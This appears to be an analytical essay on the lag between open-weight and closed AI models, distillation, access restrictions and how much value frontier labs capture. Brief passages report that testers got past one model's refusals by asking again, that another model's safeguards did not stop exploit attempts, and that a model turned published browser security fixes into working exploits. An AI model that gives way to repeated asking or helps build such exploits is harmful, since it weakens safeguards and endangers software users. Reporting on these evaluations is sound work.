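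| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Nine public and eight private tests | Time between the first closed and first open model to pass each score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Mozilla's method converts a lag in months into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human labour, that a model succeeds at half the time. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the closed leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as an open model can. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, which would put an open model at about seven, though a firm that only gives its models two-hour tasks might not notice the difference.

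Among the official evaluations, CAISI's is the least favourable to a leading open model. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the capability of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and estimates the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

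In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, so some suspicion of its evaluation is reasonable. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which of its results to publish.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, as CAISI's scores show. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

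*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 tests. It measures the lag from the day a closed model first passes a given score to the day an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Lags were nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably because developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar tasks.

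The private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly. The post nevertheless suggests that the lag is even longer in real work, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and care less about test scores. This is speculation, but most customers' problems resemble private tests more than public ones.

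How far other developers lag also depends on the skill being tested. According to Mozilla, Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website code, judged by developers who didn't know which model had written it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the same model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so in about half.

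The website ranking alone doesn't show that other developers have caught up. Kimi K3's cyber results don't support the claim by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns against treating the gap as a single number, because that hides which skills the tests cover.

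Some of the remaining difference comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next open release. An estimate made on a release day will therefore show a shorter lag for open models than an average over several months.

Researchers disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. On cyber tasks, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. On its general index, Epoch found that the gap widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and has grown since.

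Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one lab jumps ahead with an advance, and then others work out what it did. On this account, the gap will appear to grow if a researcher starts counting just before a jump, and to shrink if they start just after it. In each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model, though three eras are few to draw a trend from.

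The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the model about six months behind and called this "less months than before, but the months are denser now".

For most ordinary work, a lag of four to eight months is probably a better guess than two. The lag is likely to be longer for the cyber skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will take 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview, until May or June 2027. They could match it sooner by copying whatever made it better.

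They could also do serious damage sooner, because an attacker doesn't need the best model. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

#### The comparison that a blocked customer makes

The joint British and American test measured what the closed models could do with their safeguards switched off. Most customers can't switch the safeguards off, so a security firm whose questions Fable passes to Opus 4.8 has to compare the open model with Opus 4.8, or with whatever Fable will still do.

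Open models also refuse fewer requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. For customers in the blocked fields and for criminals, an open model could therefore replace a closed one months before it matches that model's full ability.

### Counting from a lab's first internal use

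These lags are counted from the public release of a closed model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Users of an open model therefore trail a lab's own staff by the catch-up lag plus the time the lab had its model before releasing it.

Both are known for the Mythos class. The release delay was 105 days, from first internal use on 24 February to Fable 5's launch on 9 June. Of the open models that Raschka names, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to do better than Fable 5. Its weights came out on 4 November, 148 days (just under five months) after Fable 5's launch and 253 days (more than eight months) after the first internal use.

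This assumes that Mythos Preview would have scored about as well as Fable 5. If it was weaker, an open model may have matched it earlier. This is also only one case, and the release delay was unusually long. With a one-month delay and the same catch-up lag, the total would be about six months.

The time other developers take to match a model can't be calculated if the model stays internal. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, has no release date to count from and no public test scores to match. The gap between other developers and the unreleased models that worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November is probably larger than any in the table.

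Most of the restrictions of 2026 ended well before other developers caught up. For example, OpenAI ended the waits for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within weeks by releasing the models. The time other developers take to catch up matters much more for restrictions that last, such as the one on Mythos without Fable's filters.

### Training on another model's answers

The Atlantic Council defines distillation as training a rival model on a frontier model's output. The rival developer collects many of the frontier model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to get such answers. It also bypasses the security that labs have built to protect their weights, because the rival developer never needs them.

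Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about followers who distil a competitor's model without permission. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese organisations doing this at scale, and Google has documented similar activity without clearly naming anyone. These companies have an interest in blaming their competitors' success on copying, but Mowshowitz, who thought highly of Kimi K3, also judged it "somewhat distilled".

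Restricting access should slow this kind of follower. Nobody outside a lab can collect answers from an internal-only model, and under trusted access only a small number of customers checked by the developer can. Safeguards may help too, since followers can't collect exploits from a model that refuses to write them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Those results would fit a model trained heavily on filtered answers, but Moonshot may also have put less work into cyber skills.

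A restriction slows followers more the more they rely on distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Suppose a follower needs five months to match a model and a lab holds the model back for three and a half. If the follower depends entirely on the model's answers, it can't start until the release, and it catches up eight and a half months after the lab first used the model. If it relies on its own research, it can work during the delay and catch up a month and a half after the release, so the lab will have used up most of its lead before selling the model.

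The Mythos case cannot show which is closer to the truth. The 253 days fit equally well with a follower that started in June and needed five months or one that started in February and needed eight. When a lab withholds its best model, followers can instead train on the answers of the best model still for sale.

Keeping particular companies out is difficult. The Atlantic Council notes that a restricted Chinese company can legally get access through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore, and CNAS describes the use of fraudulent credentials. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the private sector probably can't solve the problem alone, and that unauthorised distillation could weaken the incentive to invest in frontier models. Among other measures, it recommends considering trade restrictions on the companies responsible.

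### Buyers who don't wait

Followers also gain customers from a restriction. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States can't stay ahead by denying its models to others. They accept that a Mythos-class model with broken safeguards could give a hostile actor real advantages, but they object that denial doesn't work and pushes the rest of the world towards Chinese suppliers.

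Graylin and Rosenwasser's main example is the Commerce Department's June directive, which took Fable 5 offline. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence.

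However, this can't all have been a response to the directive. A model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train, so the directive can have influenced only when and how Z.ai released and advertised it. Sakana's slogan is better evidence, because a company uses such a slogan only if it thinks buyers are worried.

#### Traffic on OpenRouter

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to the model they choose. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek had just overtaken Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks.

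These figures are weak evidence about the whole market because they cover only traffic through OpenRouter. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic, for example, doesn't appear in them. People who use a routing service like to switch between models and probably care more than most about price. The figures are also in tokens, and customers use more tokens when tokens are cheap. Much of the growth probably came before the restrictions of 2026, in which case price explains it better than fear of losing access.

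Open models have many users elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months more recent.

A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests that switching to open models is harder than the traffic implies. 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Developers complained more about the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) than about poor performance (17%). Mozilla campaigns for open software, which makes its findings against open models more believable.

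#### The case against denial

Graylin and Rosenwasser compare controls on models with the earlier controls on AI chips. They argue that three years of chip controls narrowed the gap between Chinese and American developers by pushing Chinese developers to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. The measurements above only partly support this argument. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, and CAISI estimated the gap at eight months in May. No one knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese developers with more chips might have caught up sooner.

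Their argument about trust is stronger. Like Muhaj and Kennedy, they expect foreign governments to avoid a supplier whose models can become unavailable overnight. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are already built on Qwen. A ban on foreign nationals also affects the labs, where up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, adds that export restrictions can work for a while, but that the alternative suppliers they create tend to stay. Each customer who leaves also gives a competitor feedback that would have improved American models. Jamison would still restrict access for hostile governments and for capabilities with clear military uses.

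Closing access can therefore slow other developers by depriving them of answers to train on, but it can also speed them up by sending them customers. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long and how broad the restriction is. Fable 5's suspension was too short to deprive other developers of much training data, but it alarmed customers worldwide. A lasting, narrow restriction, like the one on Mythos's cyber skills, withholds the answers that matter most and gives ordinary customers little reason to leave.

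### Chinese developers hold models back too

Customers who switch to Chinese models may face restrictions there too. Jamison cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on foreign access to China's most advanced models. This evidence is second-hand, and Beijing may never adopt the controls.

The developers' releases provide firmer evidence. Epoch's data lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba had published the weights of other Qwen models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the weights later came out under a custom licence. In September, Mozilla's ranking of leading models included a separate category for models whose weights developers had promised but not yet published.

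This is still far from a general retreat, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. But withholding weights makes commercial sense for a developer that is catching up, because it can win users by giving its model away while it is well behind, and people will pay for the model once it is close to the frontier.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the catch-up lag for open models would immediately lengthen. New open releases would then have to come from developers like Amazon. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

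## Who captures the value when frontier models are sold

A competing model that nearly matches a frontier model limits what the frontier lab can charge, even if few customers switch. The lab's share of the gains therefore depends on its lead over the next-best option, and a very useful model can still earn its owner little if that lead is small.

### How a lead limits the price

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a firm if a model completes it and nothing if the model fails. The frontier model succeeds 90% of the time and costs the lab $3 to run. An open-weight model succeeds 75% of the time, and competing hosts sell it at its running cost of $1.

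With the open model, the firm gets $75 of value on average and pays $1, so it comes out $74 ahead. The frontier model gives it $90 of value. The firm will choose the frontier model only if it still comes out at least $74 ahead, so the lab can charge at most $16. After its $3 of costs, the lab keeps $13, which is about 15% of the $87 total surplus ($90 − $3).

In general, if the task is worth v, the two models succeed with probabilities q₁ (frontier) and q₂ (open), and they cost c₁ and c₂ to run, the lab's highest possible margin is (q₁ − q₂)v − (c₁ − c₂). This is the extra surplus that the frontier model creates compared with the open one, here $15 − $2. The lab's share changes a lot with the quality of the alternative:

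| The firm's next-best option | Highest price | Lab's margin | Lab's share of the $87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90 | $87 | 100% |
| An open model that succeeds 20% of the time | $71 | $68 | 78% |
| An open model that succeeds 75% of the time | $16 | $13 | 15% |
| An open model that succeeds 85% of the time | $6 | $3 | 3% |
| An equally good model from another frontier lab | $3 | $0 | 0% |

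In the last row, each lab can win the customer by charging slightly less than the other until the price reaches $3. Real labs still make some profit on the sale, because their models differ and no lab has enough chips to serve everyone.

The lab's share also depends on the cost of mistakes. If every failure costs the firm $50 to clean up, the lab's share against the 75% model rises from 15% to 25%. But if the firm can check each result for free and keep trying until one is right, the open model costs $1.33 per finished task and the frontier model $3.33, so the lab can't sell at a profit. This assumes that each attempt is independent, whereas a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. Labs should therefore keep the largest share of the value in work where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

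A lab also can't usually charge each customer a different price. At $16, any firm whose task is worth less than $100 does better with the open model. For tasks worth between about $13 and $100, the frontier model would have created more surplus than the open model, and that extra surplus is lost. A lab with many such customers would charge less than $16 and keep a smaller share of the surplus on the $100 tasks.

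### Why the labs' share could be small

The best-known estimate of what innovators keep is from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total social return from their innovations. They kept around 7% at first, but their extra profits shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of inventions, including many that nobody could patent or keep secret, so AI labs could keep a much larger share or a somewhat smaller one.

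Nordhaus's estimate accounts for time, which the pricing example leaves out. Suppose the 20% model is the only alternative for six months, open models then catch up completely, and the task stays worth doing for ten years. The lab keeps 78% of the surplus for the first six months and nothing afterwards, or about 4% of the ten-year total. It keeps less if few firms use the model in those six months. A lab that keeps releasing better models could therefore take a large share of the surplus on its current sales while most of the gains from each model go to other people.

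In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of running a model towards the cost of running it. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox: two firms selling the same thing are enough to eliminate profits. Most industries avoid it easily, but Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to it, because at least three labs sell similar models, public tests make the models easy to compare, the labs have similar costs, and routing software lets customers switch easily.

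Garicano and Saa-Requejo also stress that customers can easily switch models. A company that uses Claude gains nothing from other companies using it, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The company can change supplier by editing a configuration file. Even if the frontier labs tacitly agreed to raise prices, open-weight models would limit the increase. In May 2026, MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

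That comparison exaggerates the difference, because some cheap models need more tokens to finish a job. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running one large set of tests cost $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $712 with GLM-5.2. Fable was 3.3 times as expensive as Kimi K3 per output token, but only 2.3 times as expensive for the whole job. Plenty of customers paid for Fable even though it cost almost eight times as much as GLM-5.2.

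#### Suppliers and the next training run

The labs have to share any margin they earn with powerful suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and three companies make nearly all the memory. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think these suppliers will keep much of the value, along with the firms that reorganise their work around AI. They also point out that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products when they could raise prices, and they explain this as a way to grow the market. The rationing weakens their argument somewhat, because a lab that has secured chips below the market price keeps part of the benefit until its contract ends.

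The labs also have to pay for the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by roughly 2.4 every year since 2016. A lab that stops investing to collect its profits soon loses its lead. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but the company had spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980.

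Narayanan and Kapur looked at six older industries that needed huge investment, such as railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%. Fibre-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices collapsed, and telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. If AI companies earned a 5% net margin, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year for five years to recoup the $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment projected by the early 2030s. Revenue of $32 trillion is about a quarter of the world's current annual economic output.

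Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead attributes the low profits of railway, electricity and telecom companies to regulation. If Kshirsagar is right, these industries are poor precedents for AI labs, whose prices are not regulated.

Who captures the value also depends on how much work an older or cheaper model can do well enough. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) treats this as an open question. If an open model succeeds 85% of the time on most paid work, the third-from-last row of the table overstates how much value the labs capture. If it succeeds 20% of the time, even a short lead is very profitable.

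### Why the labs' share could be large

The pricing example assumes that good alternatives exist, but they might disappear. Korinek and Vipra point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that a frontier model costs a lot to train and comparatively little to run, so a lab with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales. One model can also write code, edit text and give health advice, which spreads the cost over many industries.

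Training costs limit how many labs can survive. Suppose customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each lab must spend $5 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can support six labs. If training costs triple and the market doesn't grow, it can support only two. If the market also triples, it can still support six. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell in 2024 whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

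A lab could also pull ahead by using its best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and warn that it could eventually create a monopoly. They also worry about large technology companies buying AI developers or making exclusive deals with them, because the technology companies could deny competitors computing power, data or a way to reach customers.

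But their own paper shows how quickly a lead can disappear. Its first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a significant lead and OpenAI as having most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. This doesn't rule out a future monopoly, because the feedback loop might be stronger now that AI does much more of the labs' research.

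#### Products that customers can't easily leave

Narayanan and Kapur think the labs can avoid low profits. They think Garicano and Saa-Requejo are wrong to assume that labs will only ever sell access to models. A lab can sell a product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, then software that draws on a company's documents, and eventually an AI agent that works like an employee. Customers find each of these harder to replace than the underlying model.

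A company that uses an AI product builds up stored conversations, custom instructions, links to its databases and staff who know how to use it. Narayanan and Kapur think an agent that works with every team in a company could become a digital employee that nobody can fire, because it would hold knowledge that no person has. They cite Anthropic's Claude Tag, from June 2026, as perhaps the first major product of this kind.

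In the pricing example, suppose it would cost the firm $30 per task to move its documents and retrain its staff for the open model. The lab can now charge $46 and keep $43, which raises its share from 15% to 49% even though its model is no better. But customers can often anticipate this, so a lab may have to offer large discounts to win a firm, which offset some of the later profit.

Labs could also charge for results, for example with a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves. This would avoid the problem of a single price, because firms with more valuable tasks would pay more. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect it soon, since the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a result. With a fee per complaint, a customer could put several problems into one complaint, and the lab could close complaints it hadn't solved.

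Data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, give some evidence of how strong this lock-in is so far. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models processed about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models with about 90% of their performance cost $0.23. Customers were paying this large premium even though the service is designed to make switching easy. By July 2026, however, the closed models of the four leading American labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their own traffic had grown almost 40-fold in 18 months. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The strongest forms of lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur describe come from products that customers buy directly, so OpenRouter's data are of little use for measuring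 them.

### What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

Anthropic published its results when it filed to go public, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the latest figures. OpenAI's results come from investor documents, as reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news article that cites the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted results leave out pay in company stock, among other things.

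| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.2 billion | About +$2.6 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in one quarter, but its adjusted profit rose by only a few hundred million dollars, or roughly six cents per extra dollar of revenue. The company blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than power from its multi-year deals. This is good evidence for Garicano and Saa-Requejo's point about suppliers. The low profit growth may not last, because Anthropic is replacing the short contracts with cheaper long-term capacity.

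Without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. That quarter included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which is more than the entire decline.

Prices are falling, but slowly compared with the growth in sales. Anthropic says lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or around 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. OpenAI has also cut prices on its newest models to win business customers. If the labs were already in the Bertrand paradox, they would have had to cut prices much further.

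PitchBook (2026), a research firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, meaning that about 56 cents of each dollar of sales went to providing the service. The estimate predates the public filing and relies on data about computing, so it could be off by a fair amount. But it is well above zero, so Anthropic wasn't selling at cost.

A lab can have a high gross margin and still keep a small share of the surplus. In the pricing example, the lab charges $16 for something that costs it $3, a gross margin of 81%, but keeps only 15% of the surplus. If PitchBook is right, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded the cost of providing its service by about $5.1 billion. That would be 31% of the surplus if the service was worth twice what customers paid, and 10% if it was worth five times what they paid. Anthropic's accounts can't show which is closer, because they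 record what customers paid and not the most they would have paid.

It's also hard to tell from the accounts whether customers are locked in. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for tokens, and a smaller part from subscriptions. This doesn't establish that Anthropic mostly sells raw access to its models, because a lab can also charge by the token for a coding agent.

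OpenAI's accounts are harder to reconcile with the idea that labs capture much of the value their models create. Its adjusted loss was larger than its revenue, even before counting a further $2.6 billion in stock pay. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, adds that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Still, much of a lab's spending goes on future models, and a company can make large losses while building a very profitable business.

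Investors seem to expect Anthropic to earn large profits. PitchBook calculates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, the company would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is five to seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. The owners' wealth has therefore already grown far more than the company's profits, and much of that wealth will disappear if the margins later do.

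### How restriction changes the labs' share

A lab that restricts its own model loses sales and gets little in return. Suppose the lab in the pricing example could earn $13 million by selling a million tasks at its $13 margin. If it serves only a tenth of those customers, the rest use the open model. The approved customers can also use the open model, so they still won't pay more than $16, and the lab earns $1.3 million.

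A restriction that removes the alternatives works differently, because it can raise the lab's share of the surplus by making everyone else worse off. Suppose a government bans the open model that succeeds 75% of the time, leaving the 20% model, and also limits the lab to approved customers. The lab's margin rises to $68 per task, so it needs only 19% of its former customers to earn the same $13 million. Every customer, approved or not, comes out $19 ahead instead of $74. If the lab keeps that 19%, the total surplus falls from $87 million to about $32 million, and the lab's share rises from 15% to 41% though it earns no more.

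Most of the 2026 restrictions were closer to the first case, since customers could still use open models and older closed ones. The White House's vetting scheme was also due to exempt lower-cost open models. Anthropic charges the same price for the restricted Claude Mythos as for Fable, so it hasn't used the restriction to charge more.

Approved customers might pay extra if they compete with firms that can't get the model. Korinek and Vipra note that Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley had early access to GPT-4, which gave them an advantage over their competitors. In purely competitive work, a lab can earn more than its model adds to the economy. For example, if only one of the two trading firms that split $10 million a year has a model twice as strong, it gets $6.7 million and the other gets $3.3 million. If a single lab sells this model, each firm will pay up to about $1.7 million to avoid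 falling behind. If both pay that much, they still split the same $10 million, but $3.3 million of it goes to the lab.

#### The few months after a release

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June that every week of delay in a model's wide release makes it harder for the lab to earn back the cost of training it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball says that labs recoup a significant part of that cost in the few months when the model is widely available and still at the frontier, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He made the argument on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers.

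Suppose a lab's margin on a new model starts high and falls steadily to zero over five months, whether or not the lab has released it. Delaying release by 13 days, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, costs the lab about 16% of what it would have earned, because the first days are the most profitable. A nine-week delay costs about 66%. The loss is smaller if competitors need the model's answers to catch up, because the delay then slows them too.

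Ball also argues that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve whichever 100 companies the government approves. Anthropic's filing supports this. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can't pay for that without a very large market.

The sales figures suggest, however, that a developer's revenue can still grow quickly during a short restriction. Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public for most of the second quarter, and its revenue still grew by 144% over the previous quarter, so customers clearly wanted its other models. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, which included Sol's last days of limited release and the delay of Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to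 demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. Both companies might have grown faster without the restrictions.

### What financial markets make of open and closed releases

If investors expect open and closed models to benefit different people, bond and share prices might change when developers release these models. Two studies have looked for such changes.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how US government bond yields, the interest rates investors earn on the bonds, moved around the releases of 23 open-weight and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025. It measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, compared with their trend. The study builds on a 2025 paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term yields fell around the releases of a set of mostly closed models.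 This was surprising because, in theory, yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer and so see less need to save.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between open and closed releases held up when Björkegren removed pairs of releases, changed the length of the window and compared the results with randomly chosen dates, although it wasn't statistically significant in every version. Neither the quality of the models nor whether an open model came from China explained the difference.

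One possible explanation is that open models let many more firms invest in AI, and their borrowing pushes up interest rates. This would fit the view that open models spread the gains more widely. Björkegren notes that many other explanations fit too, including a belief that open models make a catastrophe more likely.

There are good reasons to doubt the result. The sample is small, and in several tests the rise in yields after open releases was hard to distinguish from the trend. The method also assumes that nothing else that moves bonds coincides with the releases. The effects are also suspiciously large. Taken literally, 24 closed releases would have lowered the 30-year yield by more than three percentage points in about three years, and the open releases would have reversed most of that.

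Taboga studied share prices after the release of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The American stock market fell by 1.5% after each release, but the companies that lost the most differed between the two.

| Company | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
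| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |
| OpenAI, futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures | No data | −1.8% |

DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, and investors apparently concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, but it was one more good model on the market. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses, fell the most. Alibaba also develops open models, but it has shops, cloud services and millions of customers, and its shares barely moved.

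This is what we would expect from both the pricing example and Narayanan and Kapur's argument, since a new competitor hurts a company most when their models are nearly the same and the company has little else to sell. It also suggests that investors in July thought OpenAI and Anthropic had some protection, either from their lead or their products.

But these are only two events, and Taboga does not separate the effect of the models from other news. Both periods fell during earnings seasons, and in July semiconductor shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The choice of days also matters, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, four days before the first period starts. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are the weakest. Neither company was publicly traded, so the figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a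 few buyers can move the price.

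## When a lab gains more by keeping its best model

A lab can also make money from its best model without selling access to it. Its staff can use the model to write software, design drugs or train the next model, and the lab can sell the results. Customers are worse off than if the lab charged a high price for access, because they can't use the model at all.

### The sell-or-keep comparison

A lab that cares only about money keeps its model to itself if

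E + L > S + P + F + C

E is the profit from exclusive use, and L is the value of staying ahead for longer. S is the profit from selling access, and P is what the lab's own products would still earn if everyone else had the model. F is the value of the funding and user feedback the lab gives up by withholding the model. C is the cost of political responses, such as new regulation.

Suppose a lab that sells access to its best model would earn $20 billion a year from those sales and $12 billion from its own products, or $32 billion in total. Keeping the model to itself would give the lab a longer lead but lose it some finance, feedback and goodwill. If exclusive use would earn $30 billion a year, the lab sells access unless the longer lead is worth at least $2 billion more than those losses. If exclusive use would earn $45 billion, the lab keeps the model to itself unless the losses exceed the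 value of the longer lead by more than $13 billion.

Scarce computing power also has an opportunity cost, which is the price customers would pay for it. If the lab's staff use only chips that would have served the new model's customers, the $20 billion in lost sales already includes this cost. But if they also take chips that would have earned $15 billion from customers of older models, the gain from exclusive use falls from $45 billion to $30 billion, and the lab should sell after all.

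*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who discussed whether labs would release models that greatly speed up AI research. Twelve said a release would help competitors, and ten said labs would want the scarce chips for themselves. On the other side, ten pointed to the need for revenue and investment, and seven expected governments to intervene. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year.

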